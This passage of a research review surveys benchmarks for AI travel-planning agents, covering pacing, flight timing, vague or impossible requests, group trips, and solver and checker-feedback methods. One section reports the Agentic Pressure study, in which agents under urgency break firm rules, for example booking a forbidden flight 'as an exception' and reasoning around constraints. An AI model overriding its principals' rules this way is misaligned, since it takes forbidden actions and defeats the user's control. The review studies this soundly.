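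The better mealtimes did not increase the number of correct plans. The whole-plan pass rate for seven-day trips was zero with both prompts, and for three-day trips it fell from 3.47% to 1.74%. Moving lunch to a normal hour is easy by itself, but it can disrupt the visits before and after it.

The benchmark also requires at least four hours between meals, so a plan with breakfast at 10:00 and lunch at 13:00 fails, though many travellers would accept a three-hour gap after a late start.

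Pacing was harder to improve. Chaudhuri and colleagues set expected visit lengths by type of attraction, such as three hours for a museum and four and a half for a park, and adjusted them for the traveller. GPT-4o often planned too little for people who wanted adventure and too much moving around for those who wanted to relax. It also scheduled visits after the traveller's departure and listed activities out of order. The researchers give individual examples of these errors, so it is unclear how common they were.

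The numerical score for attraction visits is hard to interpret because it uses a scale from 0 to 1, but the highest possible score can be well below 1. GPT-4o never averaged more than 0.0171. The formula multiplies the score for visit length by the probability assigned to the number of attractions visited, so even with ideal visit lengths, a relaxed traveller on a three-day trip could score no more than about 0.37.

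*TripTailor* uses a simpler test, in which a plan passes if the time at each attraction falls within the recommended range. Between 61.5% and 65.0% of the plans from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini passed. More than a third therefore had at least one visit that was too short or too long, even though the models did not have to search for the information.

### Impossible flights between cities

The rule for linking two visits also applies to flights, where the travel time is longer and the buffer covers time at the airport. *Iti-Validator* (Gadbail, Desai and Karlapalem, 2025) asked three models for itineraries through four, five or six cities, 100 for each combination of model and number of cities, and compared the time allowed for each journey with real flight durations.

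The models were old or small even by 2025 standards. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had timing errors in 48% of its four-city itineraries and 76% of its six-city ones. GPT-4o-mini had them in 97% to 100% of its itineraries, depending on the number of cities, and Llama 2 7B had them in all of its itineraries.

These rates overstate how many trips were impossible. The prompt told the models to allow the flight time plus one hour for the airport, but the researchers describe a checker that required the flight time plus four hours. A model that followed the prompt exactly would have failed on every flight. For comparison, *TRIP-Bench* (2026) sets the buffer at 1.5 to 2.5 hours for flights and 15 to 30 minutes for trains.

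The checker also rejected timetables that allowed too much time for a journey. Llama 2 allowed five days to get from Paris to Tokyo, which would waste most of a week but would not cause a missed flight.

Some errors were too large for the buffer to explain. One itinerary left 12 hours to get from Sydney to Frankfurt, a journey that takes about 21. In another, GPT-4o-mini allowed eight hours to get from Tokyo to Dubai, about three hours too few.

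Time zones may explain much of both errors. The prompt required all times in UTC, but a model that had learned from ordinary timetables might have written local times instead. In June, Frankfurt is eight hours behind Sydney, so a 21-hour journey from Sydney to Frankfurt appears to take 13 hours on local clocks. Dubai is five hours behind Tokyo, so an 11-hour journey from Tokyo to Dubai appears to take six. If the times were local, the Tokyo itinerary would work and the Sydney one would be only about an hour short.

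## What happens when a request is vague, changes or cannot be met?

Most of the tests described so far give the agent a full list of conditions in one message, but few people write to a travel planner that way. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined more than 300,000 requests made in one month on a planning website from the travel company Trip.com. In 39.3% of them, the user gave only destinations and a number of days. Another 38.3% described what they wanted in their own words, such as a trip built around a meeting, a list of sights for each day or a Harry Potter trail. Only 22.4% ticked detailed preferences on the form, the kind of request most benchmarks imitate.

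When a request includes only the city and the number of days, a plan has almost no stated conditions to break. The planner has to guess what the traveller would enjoy, so a checker that looks only for errors cannot tell a good plan from a dull one.

The requests in the TripScore benchmark are less vague than those in the logs. Qu and colleagues added randomly chosen preferences, such as a relaxed pace or a low budget, to the minimal requests. They kept a free-form request only if it had more than ten words and didn't name any sight missing from the database.

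### How travel experts shaped the score

TripScore first checks by rule whether a plan has the right format, uses only the supplied data and makes practical sense. A plan that fails on format or data gets −3 points, and one that fails on common sense gets 0. A plan that passes gets

$$
\text{Score} = 2 + Q + wP
$$

where *Q* measures general quality from 0 to 1, *P* measures how well the plan fits the user's wishes on the same scale, and *w* is the weight on those wishes. Rules produce most of *Q*, including how full the days are and how close together the sights are. A language model judges whether the plan covers the famous landmarks and has enough variety. It also judges *P* for free-form requests, while rules do so for the others.

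Qu and colleagues set the weights by showing 203 professional trip planners pairs of workable plans for places they knew. Three of these experts judged each of 1,468 pairs, choosing the better plan or rejecting both. The researchers then searched for the weights that best reproduced the majority's choices. The best value of *w* was 0.1 for minimal requests and 1.4 for free-form ones, the lowest and highest values they tried. The experts' choices thus depended heavily on what users had written and hardly at all on the preferences the researchers had added.

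With these weights, TripScore gave the higher score to the plan the experts preferred in 60.29% of the pairs that had a clear winner, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two experts agreed with each other 71.69% of the time. The choice between two workable plans is therefore partly a matter of taste, and a small difference in TripScore is weak evidence of which one a traveller would choose.

In a later revision of the paper, with all the data supplied in advance, GPT-5.4 passed both sets of rules on about 76% of minimal requests and 70% of free-form ones. A method that combined GPT-5.4 with a solver met the format and data rules on 58% of minimal requests but only 1.8% of free-form ones, because it turned vague wishes into rigid conditions.

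Trip.com also trained a small model on the rule-based part of the score and tested the model on its website. Users accepted 16.1% of the small model's itineraries, compared with 7.35% for the commercial model it replaced. The score therefore seems to measure something users value. The low acceptance rates are harder to interpret because a person may generate several plans and need only one.

### Three skills for a conversation

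An agent that receives an incomplete request may need to ask for missing facts. When the user changes something, it has to update the plan without dropping earlier conditions. If no plan can work, it has to say so. These skills can conflict, since an agent that gives up easily will do well on impossible requests and badly on the rest.

Four recent benchmarks test how AI travel planners handle requests that are vague, change or cannot be met. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced TravelBench, which uses requests from Alibaba's map service, Amap. Much of the same team followed it with *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests group trips. *TRIP-Bench* concentrates on long conversations, and *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines changing requests with traveller profiles. A language model plays the user in the first three,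 while Trip+ uses messages written in advance.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scores from rules | Scores from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelBench, December 2025 | 500 single-turn, 500 multi-turn and 100 unsolvable requests | Unsolvable requests; deductions for faulty tool calls | Quality of all other answers |
| TRIP-Bench, February 2026 | Conversations with up to 15 user messages | All scores | None |
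| GroupTravelBench, May 2026 | 650 group chats | Wishes collected, satisfaction, fairness, validity of the plan | Quality of the conversation |
| Trip+, June 2026 | 153 conversations with 570 user messages | Type of response, feasibility, conditions, preferences | Experience of a simulated traveller |

### Asking for missing facts

In TravelBench's multi-turn tasks, the simulated user has a profile that the agent cannot see, so the agent has to ask about preferences. Cheng and colleagues chose these tasks by running each request six times with two models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1. A request counted as multi-turn if the models asked a question in every run, and as single-turn if at least four runs finished without one. A vague request that both models wrongly treated as clear could therefore be labelled single-turn, although human reviewers agreed with at least 95% of the labels in a sample.

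The results below are from late 2025, for agents with ten tools. The first two columns of figures are quality scores out of 100 from a judging model, not pass rates.

| Model | Multi-turn quality | Single-turn quality | Unsolvable requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 70.9 | 35.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 62.6 | 82.6 | 83.7% |
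| Kimi-K2 | 50.0 | 61.6 | 94.0% |

Qwen-Plus scored 20 points lower when it had to hold a conversation, while DeepSeek-V3.2's score stayed about the same. Evidently, a model that can answer a clear request can't always clarify a vague one.

Trip+ tests more directly whether an agent asks for clarification when it should. A user might write "change the restaurant" without saying which day or meal. The agent should then ask, and a rule marks it wrong if it produces a new itinerary instead. In conversations built around such problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right type of response to the ambiguous message 77% of the time. It chose better once the user had clarified the request, but it sometimes failed to use the clarification, scoring only 0.72 out of 1 for putting the final request into the plan.

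In the test described in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), the agent can learn what a simulated user wants by asking questions or by showing one or two itineraries and asking for a reaction. Showing itineraries may suit people who find it easier to recognise a good trip than to describe one.

### Keeping earlier conditions

Suppose a family asks for a hotel with free cancellation and, several messages later, moves the trip back by a day. The agent has to find new trains and recheck opening hours, and the hotel must still offer free cancellation even though the family won't repeat that condition.

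TRIP-Bench tests how models handle changes to requests for trips through two or three Chinese cities. They have 18 tools, and a conversation can involve more than 150 tool calls. Under the strict standard, a plan must pass every check. The loose standard still requires basic feasibility but allows one broken user condition and two planning faults, such as an impractical route.

The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, the best model in the February 2026 test.

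| Test set | User conditions | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2–6 | 49% | 66% |
| Medium | 7–10 | 13% | 55% |
| Hard: long conversation | 11–14 | 14% | 44% |
| Hard: impossible demands, later withdrawn | 11–14 | 0% | 18% |
| Hard: vague or shifting wishes | 11–14 | 0% | 20% |
| Hard: switching between two plans or merging them | 11–14 | 10% | 36% |

Scores fall steeply from the easy trips to the hard ones, but the hard trips also have more conditions and can be twice as long, which would lower scores even if the user sent everything at once. The percentages also imply that each hard set has only 50 tasks, so a system that scores zero could still have a true success rate of a few per cent.

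To help isolate the effect of conversation, a separate comparison tested DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning on, both in a single turn and over several turns. The model met the strict standard on 10.0% and 10.8% of tasks respectively, and the loose standard on 46.3% and 40.0%. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the trips themselves. Conversation hurt performance more on conditions that involve the whole plan, such as the order of the sights, than on isolated ones such as a hotel's cancellation policy, where the agent could correct mistakes after feedback.

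In the usual version of the test, the simulated user points out some of the agent's mistakes. Without these corrections, DeepSeek-V3.2's strict score fell from 10.8% to 5.0%, and on easy tasks it fell from 31% to 12%. A real traveller might not notice a mistake, such as a planned visit to a closed museum, and so couldn't correct it.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents lost track of conditions set earlier in a conversation. Across all the conversations in Trip+, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.77 out of 1 for keeping them, the best result of 18 models, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.55. When a message reported a problem such as bad weather or a closure, 90% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses were of the right type, a revision of the plan, but its score for making the necessary changes fell to 0.60.

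### Saying that no plan exists

TravelBench includes 100 requests classed as unsolvable because three language models agreed that an agent with the available tools could not complete them. A tool was missing, necessary information was missing or the request had no clear goal. One example is a request to set a reminder. Not all of the 100 are strictly impossible. An agent scores only if it puts a special marker in its first reply, so one that sensibly asks for a missing detail instead gets no credit.

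The set also contains no solvable requests, so an agent that gave up every time would score 100%. Kimi-K2's score of 94.0% looks less impressive beside its low scores for quality on the other tasks.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking, one of the three models that had labelled the requests, judged every one of them unsolvable when asked directly. When it later took the test as an agent, it flagged only 51.7% of them. GPT-5.1, another of the three, flagged 80.0%. The instructions differed, but the gap suggests that a model can recognise an impossible task when asked whether it is possible and still attempt it when asked to help.

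Models probably find it easier to refuse an impossible request when they have clear permission to do so. In TREK, which gives that permission, GPT-5.6 correctly refused nearly all the impossible trips. A solver can go further and prove that no plan meets the conditions.

An agent may also discover that a task cannot be completed within the rules and break one to finish it. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026) measured this in *Agentic Pressure* with 1,000 tasks adapted from TravelPlanner, two benchmarks for using websites and software tools, and a set of medical scenarios. In one travel task, the user urgently needs to reach Tokyo by 09:00, but a strict rule forbids flying. The agent searches for trains and finds that the fastest arrives five hours late. After trying the alternatives, it decides to book a flight "as an exception", when it should have explained that it could not meet both conditions.

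In rule-based checks, agents followed fewer rules under high pressure. GPT-4o's average fell from 71.1% to 54.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 69.2% to 46.8%. Repeating the rules in the instructions did not prevent GPT-4o's drop. When Jiang and colleagues kept signs of urgency away from the part of the system that planned, Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline shrank from 22.4 to 12.5 percentage points, so the urgency itself seems to have caused part of the decline.

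The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how far each agent used its reasoning to get around the rules. GPT-4o's own reasoning got one of the highest ratings, 4.6 out of 5, but a model's rating of itself is weak evidence. Both main models are old as of late 2026, and the published figures combine travel with other tasks, so the results show that some agents treat a firm rule as negotiable when it blocks the goal, but not how often current travel assistants do.

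### When travellers want different things

A request can also be impossible to meet in full because the travellers disagree. GroupTravelBench simulates group chats for parties of two to six, such as families with grandparents. Each person has private wishes, from things they insist on to things they refuse. At least two members disagree in 77.4% of the tasks. The agent can ask someone to compromise, or it can split the group for part of the trip, which lowers its score.

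The simulated travellers rarely volunteer what they want, so the agent has to ask each of them. The following results are from May 2026, with ten tools.

| Model | Wishes collected | Fairness | Valid plans | Conversation quality, from a judging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 54.2 | 8% | 92.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 52.1 | 7% | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.1, without extended reasoning | 31% | 48.1 | 1% | 85.2 |
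| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 44.9 | 12% | 62.2 |

The figures for wishes collected are low partly because the agent has many wishes to learn and only 15 to 25 rounds of conversation to learn them in. The benchmark has nearly 63,000 wishes for 2,748 people, or about 23 each. Still, DeepSeek-V4-Pro collected twice as many as the other models.

Fairness is the least satisfied person's satisfaction as a percentage of the most satisfied person's. A score near 50 means that one person typically got about half as much of what they wanted as another. The measure can mislead on its own, because a plan that disappoints everyone equally scores 100.

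Disagreement does not explain why so few plans were valid, because none of the nine validity checks requires a plan to grant anyone's wishes. The checks cover matters such as transport, lodging, the schedule and missing costs. But the agents could submit only one plan, whereas a real group could point out errors and ask for another.

GPT-5.1 scored 85.2 for the quality of its conversation, but only 1% of its plans were valid. The two scores do not contradict each other, because Cheng and colleagues told the judging model to ignore anything the rule-based checks already covered. A group that trusted the assistant because it listened well and settled arguments politely would still have little warning that the itinerary did not work.

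### Workable plans that suit the traveller badly

An older couple might ask for a relaxed holiday and receive a plan with five sights a day, from 07:30 until 21:30. If every sight is open, every journey is possible and the total is within budget, the plan could pass all the checks for feasibility and stated conditions and still exhaust them by the second evening.

Trip+ has rules for this kind of mismatch. For someone who wants a relaxed pace, a day gets full marks on these points if it has no more than three sights, lasts no more than ten hours, starts no earlier than 08:00 and includes a rest. The couple's plan would get zero for the number of sights and the length of the day. Other rules cover long local journeys and time outdoors in bad weather.

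When Gemini 3.1 Pro delivered a plan at the right point in the conversation, the plan scored 0.95 or more on dates, hotels, party size and budget. It scored 0.84 on restaurants, 0.82 on transport, 0.81 on attractions and 0.39 on comfort and pace. These scores all come from rule-based checks. About 99% of the plans had at least one pacing problem, such as too many activities, too little rest or a rushed connection.

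The agent could see that a traveller wanted a relaxed pace, but not the benchmark's cut-off for one. TREK's hidden lists of travellers' needs have the same problem. Chen and colleagues took the general topics from tourism research but chose the cut-offs themselves. A fourth sight in one day halves the mark for that item, although many people on a relaxed holiday would not mind it. The 0.39 is good evidence that the model planned fuller days than the rules allow, but weaker evidence of how tired real people would be.

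To judge the experience more broadly, Chen and colleagues had four small language models play the traveller and rate each activity for physical comfort, weather, schedule, cost and personal taste, then took the median of the four results. GPT-5.4's plans scored highest, at 0.52 out of 1, or about 3.1 on the original five-point scale, where 3 means acceptable but visibly tiring.

These ratings barely differed between the 18 planning models, whose averages all fell between 2.9 and 3.1. They also didn't closely match the quality of the plans. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 0.43 for feasibility and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88, but the simulated travellers rated Qwen's plans slightly higher. The models may all plan equally tiring trips, or the judges may tend to choose the middle of the scale.

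Human reviewers checked the ratings for 50 itineraries and found that 93.0% matched the explanation, the traveller's profile and the scoring guide. One mistake was a low schedule score for an activity at 09:02, which a judge had treated as an early start. This review tested whether the judges applied the guide consistently. No real traveller took any of the trips or rated the plans, and Chen and colleagues warn that the simulation should never replace human feedback.

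## Can solvers and automatic checkers prevent the failures?

An ordinary program can add up a budget, compare a visit with opening hours and detect a repeated restaurant far more reliably than a language model can. Researchers have combined the two in several ways. The model can translate the request into formal conditions, and a solver then does the planning. The model can also write the plan and have a checking program list the errors. In a third approach, a search program has the model write many plans and develop the most promising ones.

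Solvers and automatic checkers all raise scores, in one test from about 5% to more than 95%. But much of the gain can come from giving the system the same checks the benchmark later uses to score it. These methods also can't correct a wrong price in the data or enforce a condition that nobody wrote down.

### A budget that cannot work

Suppose a traveller wants a return flight and four nights in a hotel for no more than 500. The cheapest flight costs 200 and the cheapest room costs 80 a night. If *F* is the price of the flight and *H* is the price of a night, the conditions are

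$$
F \ge 200, \qquad H \ge 80, \qquad F + 4H \le 500
$$

The first two conditions mean the trip costs at least 200 + 4 × 80 = 520, which is over budget, so no plan exists. A solver can prove this without trying every hotel. It can also return the conditions that clash, here the two minimum prices, the four nights and the budget. If the traveller had also asked for a free museum, the solver could leave that out of the list, because dropping it would not bring the trip within budget. The traveller can then raise the budget to 520 or stay three nights for 440.

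A checking program can only judge the plans it receives. With a budget of 500, if the model proposes a room at 90, the program reports that the plan is 60 over. The model then tries a room at 80, and the plan is still 20 over. The model may keep trying until it runs out of attempts, but these failures do not prove that the trip is impossible.

### Translating the request for a solver

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to TravelPlanner. The language model rewrites the request as steps in plain English for things such as destinations, dates and transport. For a five-day trip to two cities, the steps create three travel dates, put the first on day one and the last on day five, and leave the middle one open.

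The model then turns each step into Python code, which fetches the flights, hotels and restaurants from the database and passes the conditions to a solver called Z3. The solver has up to 30 minutes to find a combination that meets them all. Finally, the model puts the result into words. Its prompt includes three worked examples written by the researchers.

The results for the 1,000 test requests show how many plans the system delivered and how many passed every check.

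| Model writing the code | Delivered a plan | Passed every check | Delivered a plan that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.4% | 93.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4 | 91.5% | 90.2% | 1.3% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 67.8% | 2.1% |

These scores are much higher than the same generation of models achieved alone. OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger model than any of the three, passed only 10.0% of the 180 validation requests without a solver, even when given all the records.

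With Mistral Large, most of the failures were also now missing plans rather than wrong ones. The system produced no plan for 30% of the requests, but 97% of the plans it did produce were correct. A missing plan is easier for a traveller to notice than an error such as choosing a hotel with a three-night minimum for a shorter stay.

The translation depends somewhat on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts, GPT-4's validation score fell from 93.3% to 86.7%. When they had GPT-4 first summarise the request in a fixed format, its test score rose to 97.0%.

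Hao and colleagues also tested 39 impossible requests for international Christmas trips. The solver identified the conflicting conditions, the model suggested a change, and a simulated user accepted or refused it. Some of these users refused to give up a particular condition, such as a non-stop flight. The system reached a workable request within ten rounds in 78.6% of cases on average. This fell to 63.7% without the solver's reasons for the failure and to 25.2% with no solver at all, so most of the benefit came from having a program test each revised request.

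A solver can also determine which sights to leave out. In *TRIP-PAL* (De la Rosa, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 listed ten sights in a city, rated their popularity and estimated how long to spend at each. A conventional planning program then chose the combination of sights with the highest total rating that would fit into eight hours.

When GPT-4 received the same information and planned the day itself, only 14 of its 100 plans were valid. It cut at least one visit short in 81 of the other 86, in one case allowing 15 minutes for the Toronto Islands instead of three hours. Some errors were trivial, such as allowing an hour and a half for the Tower of London instead of two hours. But even when the researchers ignored GPT-4's timing errors, the planning program produced the higher-rated day in 79 of the 100 tasks.

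The planning program always finds the best day plan for the numbers it receives, but it can be slow. For one set of 18 sights in Rome, it took about 800 seconds longer than GPT-4.

### Conditions the designers did not foresee

Most solver systems handle only the kinds of condition their designers expected. In *CRAFT*, Elmahallawy and Eldawy (2026) try to avoid this limit for road trips in California. For each request, a language model writes four short functions that define what a fixed search program tracks. If the driver of an electric car asks to stop at a park and then a restaurant, the functions track the remaining charge and the stops already made. The search program then finds the route on a real road map.

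With GPT-4.1 writing the functions, the system answered 934 of 1,000 requests correctly. GPT-4.1 alone answered 265 correctly, but it had to name the stops from memory, so its lack of a map as well as its planning ability affected its score. The system also recognised 48 of the 50 impossible requests, compared with one for GPT-4.1 alone.

The system failed in 66 cases. In 25, the code did not run or took too long. In 26, the system reported that no route existed when one did. In the other 15, it returned a route that broke a condition. The trips are drives with a few stops, so they are simpler than a week's holiday with hotels and meals.

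Vague wishes are harder to translate, which is why GPT-5.4 with a solver failed almost all of TripScore's free-form requests.

### Sending the errors back to the model

An alternative is to let the model write the itinerary and have programs check it for mistakes. In spring 2024, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues tested this on TravelPlanner in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*. One program first confirms that the plan is in a readable format. Others then check the budget, room type, restaurants and remaining constraints. If any program finds a problem, the system sends the error messages back to the model, which writes a new plan. The loop ends when the plan passes or after ten rounds.

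Later that year, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with newer models and added the city puzzles from NATURAL PLAN. *LLMPC* (Maher, 2025) used a similar loop for the puzzles, in which a program lists the conditions each answer fails to meet. In every test below, the models had all the facts in advance.

| Model | Test | One attempt | With feedback | Maximum rounds | Source |
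|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | TravelPlanner, 180 validation requests | 4.4% | 20.6% | 10 | Gundawar and colleagues, May 2024 |
| GPT-4o | TravelPlanner, 180 validation requests | 8.3% | 23.9% | 10 | Gundawar and colleagues, November 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | TravelPlanner, 180 validation requests | 4.4% | 25.0% | 10 | Gundawar and colleagues, November 2024 |
| GPT-4o | NATURAL PLAN trips | 3.4% | 40.0% | 10 | Gundawar and colleagues, November 2024 |
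| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | NATURAL PLAN trips | 39.4% | 47.0% | 10 | Gundawar and colleagues, November 2024 |
| GPT-4o | NATURAL PLAN trips | 14.5% | 44.6% | 7 | Maher, February 2025 |

The two studies that tested GPT-4o on the city puzzles report different starting scores, 3.4% and 14.5%, so their gains are not directly comparable. The difference may be due to Maher writing his own prompts. Most of his improvement came within three rounds, which brought the score to 36.3%, compared with 41.3% after five.

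Feedback helped much less on the largest puzzles. Of the 200 with ten cities, GPT-4o solved none alone and six with feedback, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from eight to 15. The model may learn from an error message that there is no flight between the third and fourth cities, but it still has to find an order that fixes this without breaking another constraint.

Repairs can also cause new errors. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, with a loop that corrected only the budget, the share of GPT-4o's plans that met every hard constraint rose from 50% to 60%, but the share of commonsense checks passed fell from 88.9% to 81.1%. The starting scores differ between the paper's experiments, so this is weak evidence of the side effect's size.

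### Knowing the conditions is not enough

A model could fail to repair a plan because it misunderstood the feedback, or because it understood the feedback but still couldn't write a plan that fitted. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, October 2026) helps separate these two causes. It presents a system that works out a user's conditions one at a time.

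The system starts with no confirmed conditions. If feedback suggests, for example, that the user wants a private room, the system adds that condition provisionally and has the model write plans that satisfy it. It drops the condition if later feedback contradicts it, and confirms it if feedback on several plans in a row doesn't. Each confirmed condition adds a step to a path through a tree.

Li and colleagues tested two models on the same 50 TravelPlanner validation requests. The models had the records in advance and received messages from the benchmark's own checks.

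| Model | All stated conditions identified | Final plan passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 90% |

The system identified the conditions about equally often with both models, but it produced more than five times as many correct plans with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as with Qwen3-4B. With Qwen3-4B, it identified every condition for 42 requests but only eight of its plans passed, so at least 34 plans failed even though the system had missed none of the user's conditions.

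Some of those plans may have broken commonsense rules, since the tree contained only the user's stated conditions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed more requests than those for which it had identified every condition, presumably because some plans met an unidentified condition by chance or because the model read that condition directly from the request. Li and colleagues did not test either model without the tree on these requests, so the 90% does not show how much the tree helped.

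### Searching through many plans

A feedback loop usually improves one plan at a time and can get stuck if that plan began with a bad choice of city or hotel. Search methods keep several alternative plans.

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes Mind Evolution, a method modelled on natural selection. The model writes a set of plans, and a program scores each one and lists its faults. The system then picks some plans, favouring those with higher scores, and has the model combine and revise them. The model acts first as a critic, who explains the faults, and then as an author, who rewrites the plan. Four groups of plans develop in parallel and occasionally exchange their best plans. The process runs for up to ten generations and can produce 800 plans for one request.

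On TravelPlanner, with the records supplied, this method raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's success rate from 5.6% to 95.6%, consistent with 10 and 172 of the 180 validation requests. When the researchers passed the unsolved requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the combined system solved all of them.

Without the evolution, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 55.6% by writing up to 800 independent plans per request and keeping any that passed. If every request had the same 5.6% chance of being solved on each attempt, 800 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The chance must have been far lower for many requests, so more guesses helped little. Revising and combining plans solved most of the remaining requests.

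Xiao and colleagues applied a tree search method, HyperMCTS, to DeepPlanning in September 2026. It makes the main decisions in stages: the outbound journey, the hotel, each day's plan and the journey home. It completes a plan from one branch, scores that plan, and uses the score to choose which branch to explore next.

An ordinary tree search stores these scores separately for each sequence of decisions. HyperMCTS also stores them for groups of decisions, regardless of order. If a certain flight and hotel led to a poor plan in one branch, the method can use that result when the same pair comes up in another. To choose the next decision *a* after a history *h*, it picks the one with the highest value of

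$$
Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}} + \lambda G(a)
$$

where *Q* is the average score of plans that made this decision at this point, and *N* counts how often the search has been there. The middle term favours options that the search has rarely tried. *G* is the score from groups containing the decision, and *λ* sets how much it counts.

The table shows pass rates for whole plans on DeepPlanning's 240 travel tasks, where the agents had to find their own information. The search completed at most five plans per task.

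| Model | No search | Tree search without group scores | HyperMCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10.4% | 22.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.1% | 10.1% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4% | 24.6% | 30.4% |

HyperMCTS did best with both Qwen models. With Sonnet 4.6, another search method, FLARE, reached 32.1%. FLARE starts a new search after each decision, which takes more calls to the model.

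With HyperMCTS, Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of the English tasks but 7.5% of the Chinese ones, a gap the averages don't show. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model's abilities differ between the two languages, and searching evidently did not make up for that.

### Dividing the work among agents

Another approach is to divide the task among several agents. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses five, all language models. One searches for information, one lists the stated and unstated conditions, one writes the plan and one checks it. If the check indicates that no plan can work with the available information, the fifth agent suggests a new search. In one example, no home in the chosen cities offered a private room and accepted children under ten, so this agent recommended trying a different city.

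ATLAS passed 44.4% of requests on TravelPlanner, compared with 23.3% for the best alternative. In a separate test with live web search and follow-up requests from the user, it passed 84%. ReAct, a common method that alternates reasoning with tool calls, passed 59%, and a single agent passed 27%. The two tests used different tasks and conditions, so the higher live score does not mean the real web is easier than TravelPlanner's sandbox.

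The checker in ATLAS is itself a language model, so its decision that no plan exists is a judgement rather than a proof. However, this also lets ATLAS look for problems that nobody has written a program to detect. Such teams can also be trained, as Bui and colleagues did for HiMAP-Travel.

### What a guarantee covers

In their November 2024 paper, Gundawar and colleagues write that every output of their system is "guaranteed correct", and de la Rosa and colleagues describe their plans as valid by definition. These claims are true in the narrow sense that a plan from a sound solver meets every condition in the solver's input. The traveller's trip can still fail in at least three ways.

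The trip with a budget of 520 shows how each of them can occur without any mistake by the solver. If the model writes three nights instead of four, the solver will find a trip for 440 and return it as valid, although the traveller has nowhere to sleep on the last night. If two people are travelling and the model leaves out the second, the plan will lack the second 200 flight. If the airline has raised the fare to 230 since the database was last updated, the trip will cost 550, which exceeds the budget.

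In the tests by Hao and colleagues, between 1.3% and 2.1% of requests received a plan that the solver had found valid but that failed the benchmark's checks. Either the code did not match the request and the benchmark's rules, or the model misreported the solver's answer. The 26 false reports in CRAFT that no route existed show that a proof of impossibility can also be wrong if the translation is wrong, because the solver proves only that the translated request has no solution.

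Bad data is harder to measure, because benchmark scoring assumes that the benchmark's own database is correct. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect incorrect information in the database. In TRIP-PAL, GPT-4 supplied the visit lengths, and the researchers assigned the travel times between sights at random. The planning program's timetables were valid for those numbers, but a visitor to Paris could not rely on them.

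The checking program can also have the wrong rules, as Iti-Validator's did when it demanded more airport time than the prompt.

For feedback loops, the guarantee also depends on what the system does when it runs out of attempts. In the first study by Gundawar and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo delivered a plan for every request, but only 20.6% passed. A good checker can ensure that no bad plan gets through, but the system would have had to return nothing for the other 79.4% of requests. De la Rosa and colleagues make a related objection, that a loop without a formal planner cannot guarantee a plan that meets all the constraints. They mean a guarantee that the system will find a good plan, which only a complete search can provide.

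### When the system has the benchmark's own checker

Many comparisons between language models with and without help are uneven because the methods receive different information about the scoring while they plan. A method that can submit a plan several times, and gets corrections each time, will probably score higher than one that submits only once.

| Method | Feedback during planning |
|---|---|
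| Gundawar and colleagues, both studies | Error messages from the benchmarks' own checking code |
| Lee and colleagues | Scores and error messages from a program written for each benchmark |
| Li and colleagues | Messages from TravelPlanner's individual checks |
| Xiao and colleagues | DeepPlanning's composite score, calculated by checking programs |
| Hao and colleagues | The solver's result; the researchers put the rules into the examples beforehand |
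| Choi and colleagues | Comments from another language model |

The checker reveals unstated rules, such as TravelPlanner's ban on repeating a restaurant. The system can also use the checker's results to decide which plans to keep and when to stop.

HyperMCTS ends its search early if a plan scores at least 0.95. No faulty plan can score that high on DeepPlanning, so the search stops early only when it has found a plan that passes every check. Otherwise, the system returns its highest-scoring plan. The 33.8% with search is therefore close to the share of tasks for which at least one of up to five plans was fully correct, while the 10.4% without search is for single attempts.

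If each attempt at each task had an independent 10.4% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one correct plan in

$$
1 - (1 - 0.104)^5 \approx 0.42
$$

or 42% of tasks. The real figure would be lower, because some tasks are much harder than others. But the calculation shows that extra attempts and a reliable way to choose among them could account for a large part of the rise from 10.4% to 33.8%. The comparison with ordinary tree search is fairer, since it used the same model and the same number of plans. By that measure, sharing scores between groups of decisions added 11.7 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B. Even this may be slightly generous, because the researchers reported the best of five settings for *λ*, and the others gave between 30.0% and 32.5%.

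Lee and colleagues gave the independent guesses the same checker and the same limit of 800 plans as their search method, which made the comparison fair. The improvement from 55.6% to 95.6% is therefore good evidence for the method. The larger improvement, from 5.6% to 95.6%, also reflects the checker and hundreds of extra attempts.

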